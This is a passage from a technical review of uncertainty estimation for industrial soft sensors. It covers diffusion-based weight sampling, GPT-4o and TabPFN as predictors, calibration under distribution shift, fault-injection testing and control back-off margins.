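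The mismatch measure still gives only a small penalty for missing plausible weights. If two separate groups of weights are equally plausible and the sampler finds only one, the measure is just $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above its minimum. Training uses only the sampler's own paths, so it gives no sign of the other group if no path reaches it. Two-dimensional examples are a weak test of this problem because groups are easier to find in such a small space.

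### What "no calibration data" means

Ma and colleagues describe DiffUQ's uncertainty as intrinsically calibrated. They argue that other methods need recalibration because they approximate the posterior badly, so an accurate sampler should not need it. Skipping recalibration would save a good deal of data. The blast-furnace study, for example, set aside 16% of its samples for recalibration.

The argument assumes that the model and the prior are right. In the invented column, even exact Bayesian averaging gives false confidence if every candidate is a straight line or the prior is too narrow. So a plant still needs fresh laboratory results to check whether DiffUQ's intervals are calibrated, even if it never uses those results to adjust the intervals.

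### The penicillin and ammonia tests

In the penicillin test, a linear soft sensor estimated the concentration of phenylacetic acid in simulated batches from Raman spectra recorded every 12 minutes. Ma and colleagues trained on batches 1–60, which ran open-loop or under manual control, and tested on batches 61–90, where a soft sensor controlled the acid. Testing under a different form of control is realistic, but they filled in the acid values between laboratory samples with smooth curves, so many of the "true" values are interpolated and neighbouring ones are far from independent.

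The ammonia test used 26 process variables from a real plant to estimate leftover carbon monoxide. The first 80% of the samples in time order were used for training and the last 20% for testing. The table shows results with 64 samples of the weights, or 64 networks for the ensemble. No method was recalibrated.

| Method | Penicillin: ECE | Penicillin: $R^2$ | Ammonia: ECE | Ammonia: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
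| DiffUQ | 0.043 | 0.911 | 0.008 | 0.957 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.049 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.908 | 0.023 | 0.949 |
| Stein sampling | 0.111 | 0.813 | 0.013 | 0.952 |
| Single network with noise output | 0.133 | 0.902 | 0.032 | 0.943 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.142 | 0.736 | 0.106 | 0.914 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.204 | 0.899 | 0.020 | 0.952 |

DiffUQ had the lowest ECE and the highest $R^2$ in both tests. On the penicillin data, its ECE was only slightly lower than that of mean-field inference (0.043 against 0.049), and the mean-field figure varied by 0.007 between runs. On the ammonia data, when both methods used only four samples, Stein sampling had a slightly lower ECE than DiffUQ (0.006 against 0.009), but its mean squared error was 16% higher. DiffUQ's largest gap between stated and actual coverage at any level was 2.3 percentage points for ammonia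 and 7.2 for penicillin.

ECE can be low even when stated uncertainty is unrelated to the errors, so the negative log-likelihood is a useful second measure. It is lower when a method assigns higher probability density to the values that occurred. On the ammonia data, DiffUQ assigned them about 9% more density than the deep ensemble did, and 16% more than the single network.

Ma and colleagues showed that DiffUQ is better calibrated than an unadjusted deep ensemble, but they did not compare it with a recalibrated one. A plant could recalibrate an ensemble with a modest number of laboratory results, and the ensemble's ECE of 0.023 leaves little to correct.

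### Do the sampled networks disagree?

DiffUQ did as well on the ammonia data with 4 samples as with 128. Ma and colleagues say a few samples are enough because training steers each path towards plausible weights. Another explanation is that the sampled networks are nearly the same.

The published errors allow a rough check. If the networks' estimates for a typical case have variance $V$, the mean squared error of an average of $n$ networks is

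$$\text{MSE}_n = \text{MSE}_\infty + \frac{V}{n}.$$

For Monte Carlo dropout, the error fell from 0.0602 with 4 samples to 0.0498 with 128, which implies that $V$ is about 0.043. DiffUQ's error was 0.0250 with either number of samples, so its $V$ is close to zero. Allowing for variation between runs, $V$ is at most about 0.002, less than a tenth of the squared error. Nearly all of DiffUQ's predicted uncertainty on these data must therefore have come from the noise output, which the single network also has.

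The networks can reasonably agree in familiar conditions, but they need to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and the published design gives some reason to doubt that they will disagree enough. The ammonia soft sensor has about 1,000 weights, but the control network's layers are only 32 units wide. If its last layer is an ordinary linear one, its pushes on the weights can vary in at most 32 independent directions. In all other directions, only the noise can make the samples differ. Calibration got slightly worse when Ma and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 0.001, where the noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight. The prior's standard deviation is 1, and a weight that the records don't constrain should keep that full spread. A larger control network did not help in their tests, which they attributed to errors from simulating the paths in steps.

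Neither test included deliberately extreme or faulty inputs. Ma and colleagues did not use the penicillin data set's ten batches with simulated process faults (91–100). *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) used a simple shift test, training models to predict the energy needs of buildings with small window areas and testing them on buildings with the next larger window area. Coverage fell to between 2% and 4% for five methods, including split conformal prediction. Gaussian processes had the highest coverage in such tests, but also the widest intervals.

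### A language model as the soft sensor

Tong and colleagues replace the trained model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model. GPT-4o first ranks the process variables by importance, using their names and retrieved technical documents. It chose 11 of 22 variables for a simulated penicillin fermentation and 4 of 7 for a polypropylene plant. The software then writes a text prompt containing some past samples, each with its readings and laboratory result, followed by the readings for the new case. GPT-4o returns an estimate, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an explanation. The method requires no training, and the same template works for any plant.

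One version uses 20 randomly chosen past samples for a whole group of cases. Its average error was 3.25 g/L for penicillin, compared with 3.51 for a random forest, and 0.32 for the melt flow rate of polypropylene, compared with 0.42. A retrieval version searches a pool of 200 past samples for those most similar to each new case. With ten of these samples, the average error fell to 0.65 g/L for penicillin, compared with 1.20 for a random forest, and to 0.25 for melt flow rate, compared with 0.30.

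These comparisons favour the language model. The random forest and the other competing models trained on only the 5 to 20 samples in the prompt, although 200 were available and a real plant would use all its records. Tong and colleagues also drew the past samples at random from the same three penicillin batches as the test cases. With 200 samples spread over about 660 hours of fermentation, a test case was typically within two hours of a sample with a known result. A soft sensor in service would have to make predictions for new batches, without any later samples to draw on.

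GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it sometimes copied the value of a similar example. In one polypropylene case, the explanation was that the hydrogen ratio was the same as in the first example, whose melt flow rate was 1.335. GPT-4o returned 1.335 with a confidence score of 0.9, while the laboratory value was 1.361. Copying the most similar example works well within the range of the records but, like a regression tree, it can never give a value outside that range.

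The average errors also obscure some large errors, which a confidence measure should flag. With five retrieved samples, the average penicillin error was 0.91 but the RMSE was 2.54, almost three times as high. For normally distributed errors, the RMSE would be only about 1.25 times the average error. Two of the four competing models, a nearest-neighbour model and the random forest, had a lower RMSE.

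### Ten repeats and a stated score

One of the two ways Tong and colleagues measure confidence is to send the same prompt ten times and build a 95% confidence interval from the answers. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities, so repeated answers can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, so the ten answers should be identical apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the computing hardware.

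The paper sets the temperature to 0 and gives no other value for the repeats, but the answers in its plots differ. Either the repeats ran at a higher temperature or the interval reflects incidental variation in the computation. If GPT-4o returned 1.48% impurity ten times for the column at a load of 1.15, the interval would have zero width and miss the true value of 1.82%.

Raising the temperature would not turn the spread of repeated answers into a prediction interval. The spread measures how evenly the model divides its probability among different numbers for one prompt, which has no necessary connection to laboratory noise or missing data. An ordinary confidence interval also describes the average answer, so it narrows as the number of repeats grows. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten of them give an interval of ±0.07 and a hundred give ±0.02, though the soft sensor is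 no more accurate.

Tong and colleagues report that narrow intervals went with good estimates in their plots, but they do not report coverage. They repeated the estimates only for the version with random samples. The more accurate retrieval version made each estimate once, so it has no intervals.

Their other measure is the confidence score. Most scores were between 0.8 and 1, and errors were smaller at the top of that range. But the score barely changes even when accuracy changes a lot. Using retrieved samples instead of random ones raised the average score on the penicillin data from 0.860 to 0.882, while in the main tests it cut the average error to between a fifth and a third of its size. The score also has no unit, so an operator who sees 0.88 cannot tell whether the estimate might be off by 0.1 or by 5. A plant could find out by comparing past scores with laboratory results, but the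 method was meant to avoid that calibration work.

Asking for a score and an explanation did improve the predictions themselves. When Tong and colleagues removed both requests, the average penicillin error with random samples rose from 3.25 to 4.41 and the RMSE from 4.5 to 11.0.

To test whether the score tracks uncertainty, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the readings with "N/A". At 50%, the average error had risen from 0.91 to 1.91 for penicillin and from 0.25 to 0.40 for melt flow rate. The average score for penicillin fell at every step. The method's ability to run with half its inputs missing is useful, since most soft sensors would need substitute values. But "N/A" explicitly marks a problem in the prompt, whereas a transmitter that has drifted, or has failed and reads zero, supplies an ordinary-looking number.

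The results also depend on which language model the plant uses. GPT-3.5 had an average penicillin error of 2.13, more than twice GPT-4o's, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had 0.80. Current models are far stronger, so the errors would probably be smaller today. If the supplier replaced its model, the plant's soft sensor would change too, and the plant would have to validate it again.

More recent work gives the language model a smaller role. The input-correction method MCC, for example, uses one only before deployment. Zong and colleagues note that putting a language model inside the forecasting loop adds overhead and does not always bring stable gains. MCC's online numerical correction takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per step.

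### Pretrained tabular models

Models built for tables of numbers can also predict from examples without further training. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its developers trained it on around 100 million artificial data sets generated from random cause-and-effect models. They hid some of the outcomes in each data set, and the network learned to predict a distribution for them from the remaining rows. An engineer supplies the plant's records with their laboratory results and the readings for a new case, and the network returns a predictive distribution in one pass.

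This is Bayesian averaging learned in advance, with the artificial data sets as the prior. Suppose that, among artificial data sets that look like the column's records, 70% keep rising beyond a load of 1 and 30% level off. The training penalty is lowest when the network gives those outcomes 70% and 30% of the probability. Unlike DiffUQ's training, this kind heavily penalizes leaving out a plausible outcome. But the percentages come from the artificial data sets, so the interval is right for the column only if the column resembles them.

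Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tested TabPFN-3.5 as a soft sensor on 3,622 wafers from six production conditions in chip making: four in diffusion, one in etching and one in thin-film deposition. They gave the model every sensor reading for every second of processing, up to 23,000 numbers per wafer. Its average error was the lowest of nine models in all six conditions, and ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measured quality. It beat XGBoost by about 30% in one diffusion condition but by almost nothing in etching (13.36 against 13.39).

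A plant can add a new laboratory result to the reference records in seconds, whereas DiffUQ would have to retrain its control network. Each estimate took up to 5.4 seconds, which is too slow for some control loops but negligible compared with a laboratory delay of hours. The choice of records matters when there are few. With 30 reference wafers, the average error in one diffusion condition ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, depending on which 30 the researchers drew.

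Li and colleagues used only the mean of TabPFN's distribution and did not test its intervals. They also mixed data from early and late production in both training and testing, and warn that this may overestimate accuracy on later wafers. Two of them had earlier found such a loss of accuracy in an etching model, whose average error rose from 10 to 44 when the line introduced a new product with the same recipe.

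### How good are TabPFN's intervals?

Most evidence on the intervals comes from outside process plants. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes using the interval score. For a 95% interval, this score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. For the column at a load of 1.15, the straight line's ±0.14 interval misses by 0.20 and scores 8.3, while an interval from 1.1% to 2.3% would score 1.2.

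Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was consistently better. On an engineering formula for buckling with 40 training samples, TabPFN's estimates were worse, with a typical error of 0.42 standard deviations of the outcome against 0.17 for the Gaussian process. TabPFN's interval score was better, at 0.66 against 1.57, because its intervals were wide and almost always contained the true value. The Gaussian process's intervals averaged only 0.04 standard deviations wide, too narrow for its typical error. The Gaussian process scored better on a smooth wavy function that suited it, at 0.11 against 2.46. Johnson and colleagues also point out that TabPFN's distribution does not separate noise from model uncertainty. An engineer with a wide interval therefore cannot tell whether more laboratory samples would narrow it.

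*Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) measured how often prediction intervals contained the true ground conditions between test points in artificial soil cross-sections. TabPFN's 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the true values. Kriging, a form of Gaussian process, reached 90.8% but needed wider intervals. The study also tested a generative network that draws whole cross-sections, and the intervals obtained by running it repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout contained 13.9% of the true values. In one cross-section, that network's estimates were more accurate than TabPFN's, but its intervals were still far too narrow.

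Other results are less favourable. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026), which proposes a competing model, finds that a time-series version of TabPFN often gives intervals that are too narrow for electricity prices, solar energy and air quality. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models on 112 classification tasks. They used conformal prediction to give each case a set of possible classes, with a coverage target of 90%, then grouped the cases by set size and recorded coverage in the worst group.

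The pretrained models were the most accurate, but their worst-group coverage averaged about 50%, compared with 54% for boosted trees. That gap is small relative to the variation between tasks. It was wider on 20 artificial tasks with heavy noise and poorly separated classes, where worst-group coverage was 61% for the pretrained models and 84% for boosted trees. Noisy plant data could cause the same problem, though soft sensors predict numbers rather than classes.

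The available results for extreme inputs cover the accuracy of point estimates, not intervals. *TabularMath* (2026) generated arithmetic problems as tables and tested nine methods on answers beyond the training range. TabPFN-2.5 had a median $R^2$ of 0.999 within the range and 0.76 beyond it. It was the only method with a positive median beyond the range, so it extrapolates better than trees. In *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data*, Reiter, Cornet and colleagues (2026) ran TabPFN on 66 data sets of near-infrared spectra, a common input for soft sensors. With tuned preprocessing, it had the best average rank in regression, though not significantly different from that of a simple regularised linear model. Its advantage shrank on unusual spectra and on samples beyond the calibration range.

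### Generated training samples

Generative models can also fill gaps in a soft sensor's training data. Mo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Virtual Sample Generation Method*, used a clustering algorithm to find sparse regions in the data and a diffusion model to generate new samples there. They then trained the soft sensor on the real and generated samples together. On two data sets, the generated samples matched the original distribution and the soft sensor's predictions improved.

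Such gains are plausible inside the recorded range. If a plant has five records from upsets and several hundred from normal operation, generating variations on the five gives upsets more influence on the fit and smooths the fitted relation between those five records. But the original five remain the only evidence about upsets, because nothing computed from the records alone can contain more information about the plant than the records do (the data processing inequality).

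The generator must extrapolate beyond the recorded range, like any other model. If asked for column samples at a load of 1.2, it might continue the recent trend in a straight line and produce impurities near 1.53%, when the true value is 1.94%. A soft sensor trained on those samples would learn this error as if it were laboratory data. Samples from a physical simulation differ because the simulation's equations contain knowledge that is not in the records.

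Generated samples can also make stated uncertainty too small. Straight lines fitted to resampled sets of 90 column records differ by about 0.05 points at a load of 2. If a generator produced enough samples to make the dataset ten times larger, the lines would differ by about 0.016 points, but all of them would still be 2.2 points too low.

Generated samples do the most damage when they get into the calibration set. Split conformal prediction on 99 real column records gives the straight line a margin of ±0.14 points. If an engineer adds 891 generated records whose impurities lie almost on that line, the margin becomes the 942nd smallest of 990 errors. Because the 891 generated errors are all close to zero, this is the 51st smallest of the 99 real errors, about 0.066 points for evenly spread loads. An interval labelled 95% then covers only about half of the real cases.

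## Do uncertainty estimates still warn when the plant changes?

Operators can use a stated uncertainty as a warning only if it grows when the error grows. Soft-sensor papers tend to support the claim that it does with a plot, as Tong and colleagues did, or with coverage on ordinary test data. Either can look good even when the soft sensor gives no warning, because the claim combines three properties that don't always occur together.

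### Calibration, widening and ranking

Suppose the column's soft sensor has normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points in ordinary operation and 0.5 points during upsets. A tenth of the laboratory samples are taken during upsets. Three versions of the soft sensor give the same estimates but different 95% intervals.

| Version | Interval, ordinary | Interval, upsets | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, upsets | Coverage, overall |
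|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | ±0.34 | ±0.34 | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Proportional to the error, but too narrow | ±0.04 | ±0.39 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Only twice as wide in upsets | ±0.10 | ±0.20 | 95% | 30% | 89% |

The constant intervals are calibrated on average but give operators no warning. The proportional intervals are badly calibrated, but they widen tenfold in upsets, as the errors do, so multiplying them all by 2.5 gives 95% coverage in both normal operation and upsets. The intervals that only double in upsets are correctly wider for the riskier cases, but no single factor corrects their coverage in both conditions. Widening them all by about three quarters brings overall coverage to 95% but coverage in upsets only to 50%.

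Coverage and ECE measure average calibration. Grouping cases by stated uncertainty, as Levi and colleagues suggest, shows whether intervals widen enough. In one version, an engineer divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the result, and averages the squares within each group. Each average should be 1. For the proportional intervals, it is 6.25 in both ordinary operation and upsets. For the intervals that only double, it is 1 in ordinary operation and 25 in upsets. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) points out that uniform scaling can always correct the overall average, but every group can be right only if the stated uncertainties correlate with the errors.

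Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls agreement within these groups "consistency". "Adaptivity" means calibration across different input values, such as high and low load, and Pernot shows that good consistency does not imply good adaptivity. Adaptivity matters more to a plant, but *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) finds that most studies check only average calibration and consistency.

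Two common measures test how well interval width ranks cases by error. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the cases by interval width with their order by actual error, and is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Sparsification removes the most uncertain cases first and plots the average error of the rest, which should fall. The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) is the area between that plot and the best possible one, which comes from removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. Neither measure detects intervals that are all ten times too narrow, because the order stays the same.

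Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, recommend AUSE over rank correlation, but their evidence against rank correlation is weak. On simulated data whose noise varied widely, they report a correlation of only 0.03 even when the true noise level is the uncertainty estimate. Noise that varies this much should give at least 0.3, so the figure is probably a computing error.

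In a more informative test, they trained an ensemble of five networks on 100,000 points with a gap in the middle 30% of the input range, then tested it on the whole range. The ensemble's calibration error was still small, at 0.015, but its negative log-likelihood was 36, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. The ensemble must have assigned almost no probability to many of the values in the gap.

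### The 2023 image benchmark

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, ran an early large test of whether intervals stay calibrated when conditions change. They collected eight data sets in which a network estimates a number from an image, such as the count of cells under a microscope or the volume of a heart chamber. Six contained real images and two contained synthetic ones, and extra variants of the synthetic sets brought the total to twelve.

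The researchers compared ten methods, including conformal prediction, quantile regression, networks with a noise output, and ensembles. Before testing, they adjusted every method's intervals to cover 90% of a validation set that resembled the training data. On the two data sets without a shift, the five methods that always give an interval covered almost exactly 90% of the test images.

They then trained the cell counters only on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200, which resembles running the invented column beyond its recorded loads. Coverage fell to about 59% for an ensemble of networks with noise outputs and to 54% for a single such network. Coverage fell further each time they widened the gap between the training and test ranges. On the real images, none of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any data set. The best results were between 82% and 89%,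 and most methods covered only 55% to 70% on tissue images from a different hospital.

The other five methods could reject an image instead of making a prediction. The most successful type estimated how dense the training data was around each new image and rejected images in sparse regions. On the cell counts, this raised the single network's coverage from 54% to 89%, but the network then made predictions for only 54% of the images. Rejecting images based on the network's predicted variance barely helped.

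The density method helped much less on real images. For the heart chambers, it rejected 29% of the images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. This implies that the intervals covered about 68% of the rejected images, only slightly less than for the accepted ones. For the cell counts, the intervals covered only about 13% of the rejected images, so the density method was rejecting mostly bad estimates.

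Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models. Alternatively, how unusual an image looked may have had little to do with the size of the error. The training images showed hearts at the end of a contraction and the test images showed them just before one, so all the test images had changed in a similar way.

### Evidence from engineering and process data

Images are very different from temperature and flow readings, and the newer studies are closer to plant conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, whose test on buildings came up earlier, compared twelve methods on seven data sets, including data on the output of a gas-fired power plant, the strength of concrete and the remaining life of aircraft engines.

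Each method was tested on a random split, a mild shift and a hard shift. In the mild shift, training and test data covered overlapping conditions in different proportions. In the hard shift, most test cases were beyond the training range, for example the hottest quarter of a power plant's hours. The table shows average coverage for some of the methods, against a target of 95%.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
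|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |

The two Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage under hard shift because their intervals were very wide, averaging 56% and 67% of the target's range. The deep ensemble was good at identifying the riskier cases under hard shift, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between interval width and error, but it was poorly calibrated, and its intervals covered only 60% of the true values. Split conformal intervals have a constant width, so they cannot rank cases by risk.

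Careful tuning did not fix this. Settings that did better on validation data also tended to do better on the random split and under mild shift, but under hard shift the correlation with validation performance was only 0.04. For the conformal Gaussian process, changing the kernel cut coverage from 100% to 54% on a ship's gas turbine and raised it from 25% to 72% on the buildings.

A weighted conformal method that can abstain was the best at recognising unfamiliar conditions. On the five data sets whose hard-shift cases were all outside the training range, it abstained on 98% of them. On concrete, its intervals covered the true value in only 67% of the few cases where it did not abstain.

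Of the seven data sets, the closest to a soft sensor in service came from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Models trained on data from before December 2004 estimated carbon monoxide from the sensor's readings through the following winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range. Yet a Gaussian process's intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. They had contained at least 93% in held-out hours from before December, so validation gave no sign of the problem.

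Other studies find that stated uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar data. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) tested three time-series networks on eight data sets and found that their uncertainty generally rose with distance from the training data, though it sometimes fell from one data set to the next, and one network's uncertainty levelled off early. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), model uncertainty was 1.2 to 1.5 times as high for patients from a second cohort, while estimated noise hardly changed. These results do not show that uncertainty rises as much as the error.

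Detecting a change also doesn't show how much harm it does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight, and the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

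*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft sensor for nitrogen oxides that was built with measurements from only one turbine and applied to 56 others. On the measured turbine, keeping the 10% of estimates with the highest confidence cut the average error from 0.202 to 0.070, so ranking estimates by confidence was useful there. On the other turbines, the intervals were 2.5 to 8 times as wide, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Nobody can tell whether that is wide enough, because those turbines have no emissions measurements.

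The same study combines several warning signs into a trust score, using an XGBoost model that predicts the size of the error. The model was trained only on the measured turbine and, like other tree models, cannot extrapolate. It therefore cannot predict errors much larger than that turbine's, even when the soft sensor does far worse on other turbines. It gave 45% of the estimates for the other turbines its highest trust level, even though those estimates had, on average, about one input outside the measured turbine's range.

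### Changes that leave the inputs looking normal

Input checks cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were. The width of a prediction interval, an ensemble's disagreement and a language model's confidence score have the same limit, because they too depend only on the current inputs and the past records. Call any such warning signal $A(x)$ and suppose the software raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $c$. The share of samples that trigger the alarm is

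$$P(\text{alarm}) = \int_{A(x)>c} p(x)\,dx.$$

The relation between inputs and quality, $p(y \mid x)$, does not appear in this formula. If a change alters only that relation, an alarm that sounds for 1% of normal samples will still sound for 1% of samples afterwards, however large the errors become. For example, if a fouled tray in the column added 0.4 points of impurity at every load without affecting any reading, a Gaussian process would give exactly the same intervals as before. The same is true of software that uses a long history of inputs, if the pattern of that history is unchanged.

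*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same result for pretrained tabular models as the earlier study did for consumer loans. When the researchers swapped the outcome labels in the test data, accuracy fell sharply, but their input-based detector raised no more alarms than before.

Conversely, a large change in the inputs can be harmless. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated an input and an outcome that rises by half a unit for each unit of input, both with an average of 0. The averages then jumped to 20 and 10. The intervals kept their coverage and width because the relation had not changed and the prediction method used the true relation. A monitor that checks outcomes against their predicted intervals correctly gave no warning. When the averages moved only to 2 and 2, which breaks the relation, the monitor's statistic rose above $10^{255}$. A distance check on the inputs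 would have reacted far more strongly to the harmless jump than to the harmful one.

A guaranteed warning therefore needs an assumption from outside the input data, and several are available:

- **The relation has not changed, and the new conditions overlap with the old ones.** Reweighting past errors towards the new conditions then gives valid intervals, if the weights are right. The air-quality sensor broke this assumption although its inputs looked familiar.
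- **Each quality level still produces the same readings, and only the mix of quality levels has changed.** A change in quality must then show up in the inputs, and *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that the model's own output is a suitable signal to monitor.
- **Physics limits the relation.** If the column's engineers know that impurity rises by between 0 and 4 points per unit of load above $x = 1$, where it is 1.5%, then it must be between 1.50% and 2.10% at a load of 1.15. The true value is 1.82%.
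- **The plant changes slowly.** If ageing can add at most 0.02 points of impurity a day, an accurate laboratory result limits how much hidden change can build up before the next one.

The last assumption requires fresh laboratory results, so it is less useful after a sudden change. Those results help once they arrive. In simulations of a sudden jump in level, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that split conformal coverage fell to about 84%, below the 90% target, while adaptive methods that learned from each outcome stayed close to the target.

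### How soft-sensor studies test their intervals

Random splits are the most common reason a test is too easy. Neighbouring plant samples are often almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test cases into the training data. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water-quality monitoring with readings every one or two seconds, a random forest classifier scored 0.976 out of 1 on a random split and 0.341 when the test data was recorded after the training data.

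Models that read a window of recent history make the problem worse because their windows overlap. Two windows of length $L$ that start $s$ steps apart share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their readings. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) used windows of 700 readings that moved one step at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their readings. The study therefore reports random-split results only as an upper bound. Windows overlap less when a soft sensor has laboratory results every 8 hours, but neighbouring 24-hour windows would still share two thirds of their readings.

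Random splits can also lead engineers to a worse design. For one unit at the Slovnaft refinery, Mojto and colleagues repeated their model selection on 50 random splits. The selected soft sensors had at least two more inputs than those from the time-ordered split but were no more accurate.

Soft-sensor studies with uncertainty estimates vary in how well they test those estimates against plant changes. Tong and colleagues split their data at random. Ma and colleagues split their ammonia data by time, which is better, but reported calibration only for the test period as a whole. Kay and colleagues tested on later batches and a new product variant, and Mohammad injected sensor faults, which is unusual.

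Benchmarks have begun to include faults. *MuViS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) compared soft sensors from several fields only under normal conditions. Six months later, *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) added ten kinds of sensor failure and tested six types of model on nine data sets, including the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Every model did worse than always predicting the training average in at least one fault setting. Boosted trees were among the most robust. This newer benchmark measures only the accuracy of the estimates, so it does not show whether prediction intervals would have given a warning.

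### A test that could expose the failure

A sound test of a soft sensor's warnings has four parts.

**1. The data should be split by time,** with the oldest records used for training, later ones for calibration and the latest for testing. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial control data, warns that this is not enough if windows cross the boundaries between periods, or if the team uses the test period to scale the data or set alarm thresholds.

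Calibration data should keep batches and production campaigns whole. In the engineering benchmark's aircraft-engine data, calibrating on random rows instead of whole engines made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower but lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 points in the stage of engine life with the worst coverage.

**2. Holding out operating modes.** Engineers can leave a product grade, a season or the highest loads out of the training data, then test the model on what they left out. If the column's engineers fit the straight line only to loads up to 0.8, they get $\hat{y} = 0.39 + 0.8x$ with a 95% margin of ±0.09. Between loads of 0.8 and 1, its error grows from 0.11 to 0.31, so the intervals miss every held-out case. The engineers would learn this from existing records before anyone ran the column at 1.15.

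If nobody has labelled the modes, software can group the records by their inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) splits each data set into two clusters, trains mostly on one and tests mostly on the other.

**3. Inject sensor faults.** Brandt and colleagues give formulas that a plant could reuse. With each input scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and severity $s$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, some of them are:

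| Fault | Corrupted reading at step $t$ of a window of $T$ |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | $x_t + 3s$ |
| Drift | $x_t + 3s\,t/(T-1)$ |
| Noise | $x_t$ plus random noise with standard deviation $3s$ |
| Stuck sensor | $3s$ |

Each test corrupts one input. For the Tennessee Eastman plant, with 33 inputs, ten faults and 20 severities, there are 6,600 tests, which a computer can run without new laboratory work. Inputs that share a transmitter would fail at the same time, so a plant should also corrupt them together.

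If the load meter on the column reads too low by a constant amount, the straight line's interval stays at ±0.14, but its coverage falls from 95% to 71% at an offset of 0.1, 32% at 0.2 and zero at 0.3. An offset of 0.3 is about one standard deviation of the load and a third of the benchmark's maximum.

**4. Results by condition.** For each mode and fault, the report should give coverage, average interval width, average error and the number of laboratory samples. It should also give the share of large errors that came with a widened interval or an input flag, and the share of good estimates that did. Without the second share, a soft sensor that always raised an alarm would seem to catch large errors perfectly.

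Small groups can still be informative. The column's held-out loads would contain about 18 of a month's 90 samples. If the errors were independent, valid 95% intervals would miss four or more of those 18 only about 1% of the time.

Engineers with a plant simulator can also test a change that does not show in the inputs, such as the fouled tray. No soft sensor can warn of this change from the inputs alone, so the useful measurement is how large the error grows before laboratory analysis detects it.

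## What should controllers and operators do with an uncertain estimate?

A stated uncertainty is useful only if a controller or an operator acts on it. The possible responses, from mildest to strongest, are to widen the margin between the target and the limit, slow the controller, request an extra laboratory sample, hold the last good value, or switch to a simpler or safer fallback mode that does not use the estimate.

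### Widening the margin

Back-off is the safety margin that a plant keeps between its target and a limit to allow for error. Suppose the soft sensor's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the plant accepts that a share $\varepsilon$ of its product will exceed the limit. The target is then

$$\text{target} = \text{limit} - z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a violation rate of 5% and 2.33 for 1%.

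In the invented column the limit is 1.5% impurity. With a standard deviation of 0.05 points and a 5% violation rate, the back-off is 0.08 points and the target is 1.42%, which the column reaches at a load of 0.96. The ensemble whose five members disagreed had a standard deviation of 0.44 points. At the same violation rate, the back-off rises to 0.72 points and the target falls to 0.78%, so the load has to drop to 0.53.

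| Accepted violation rate | Target, standard deviation 0.05 | Target, standard deviation 0.44 | Actual rate if the model states 0.05 and the truth is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.42% | 0.78% | 34% |
| 1% | 1.38% | 0.48% | 28% |
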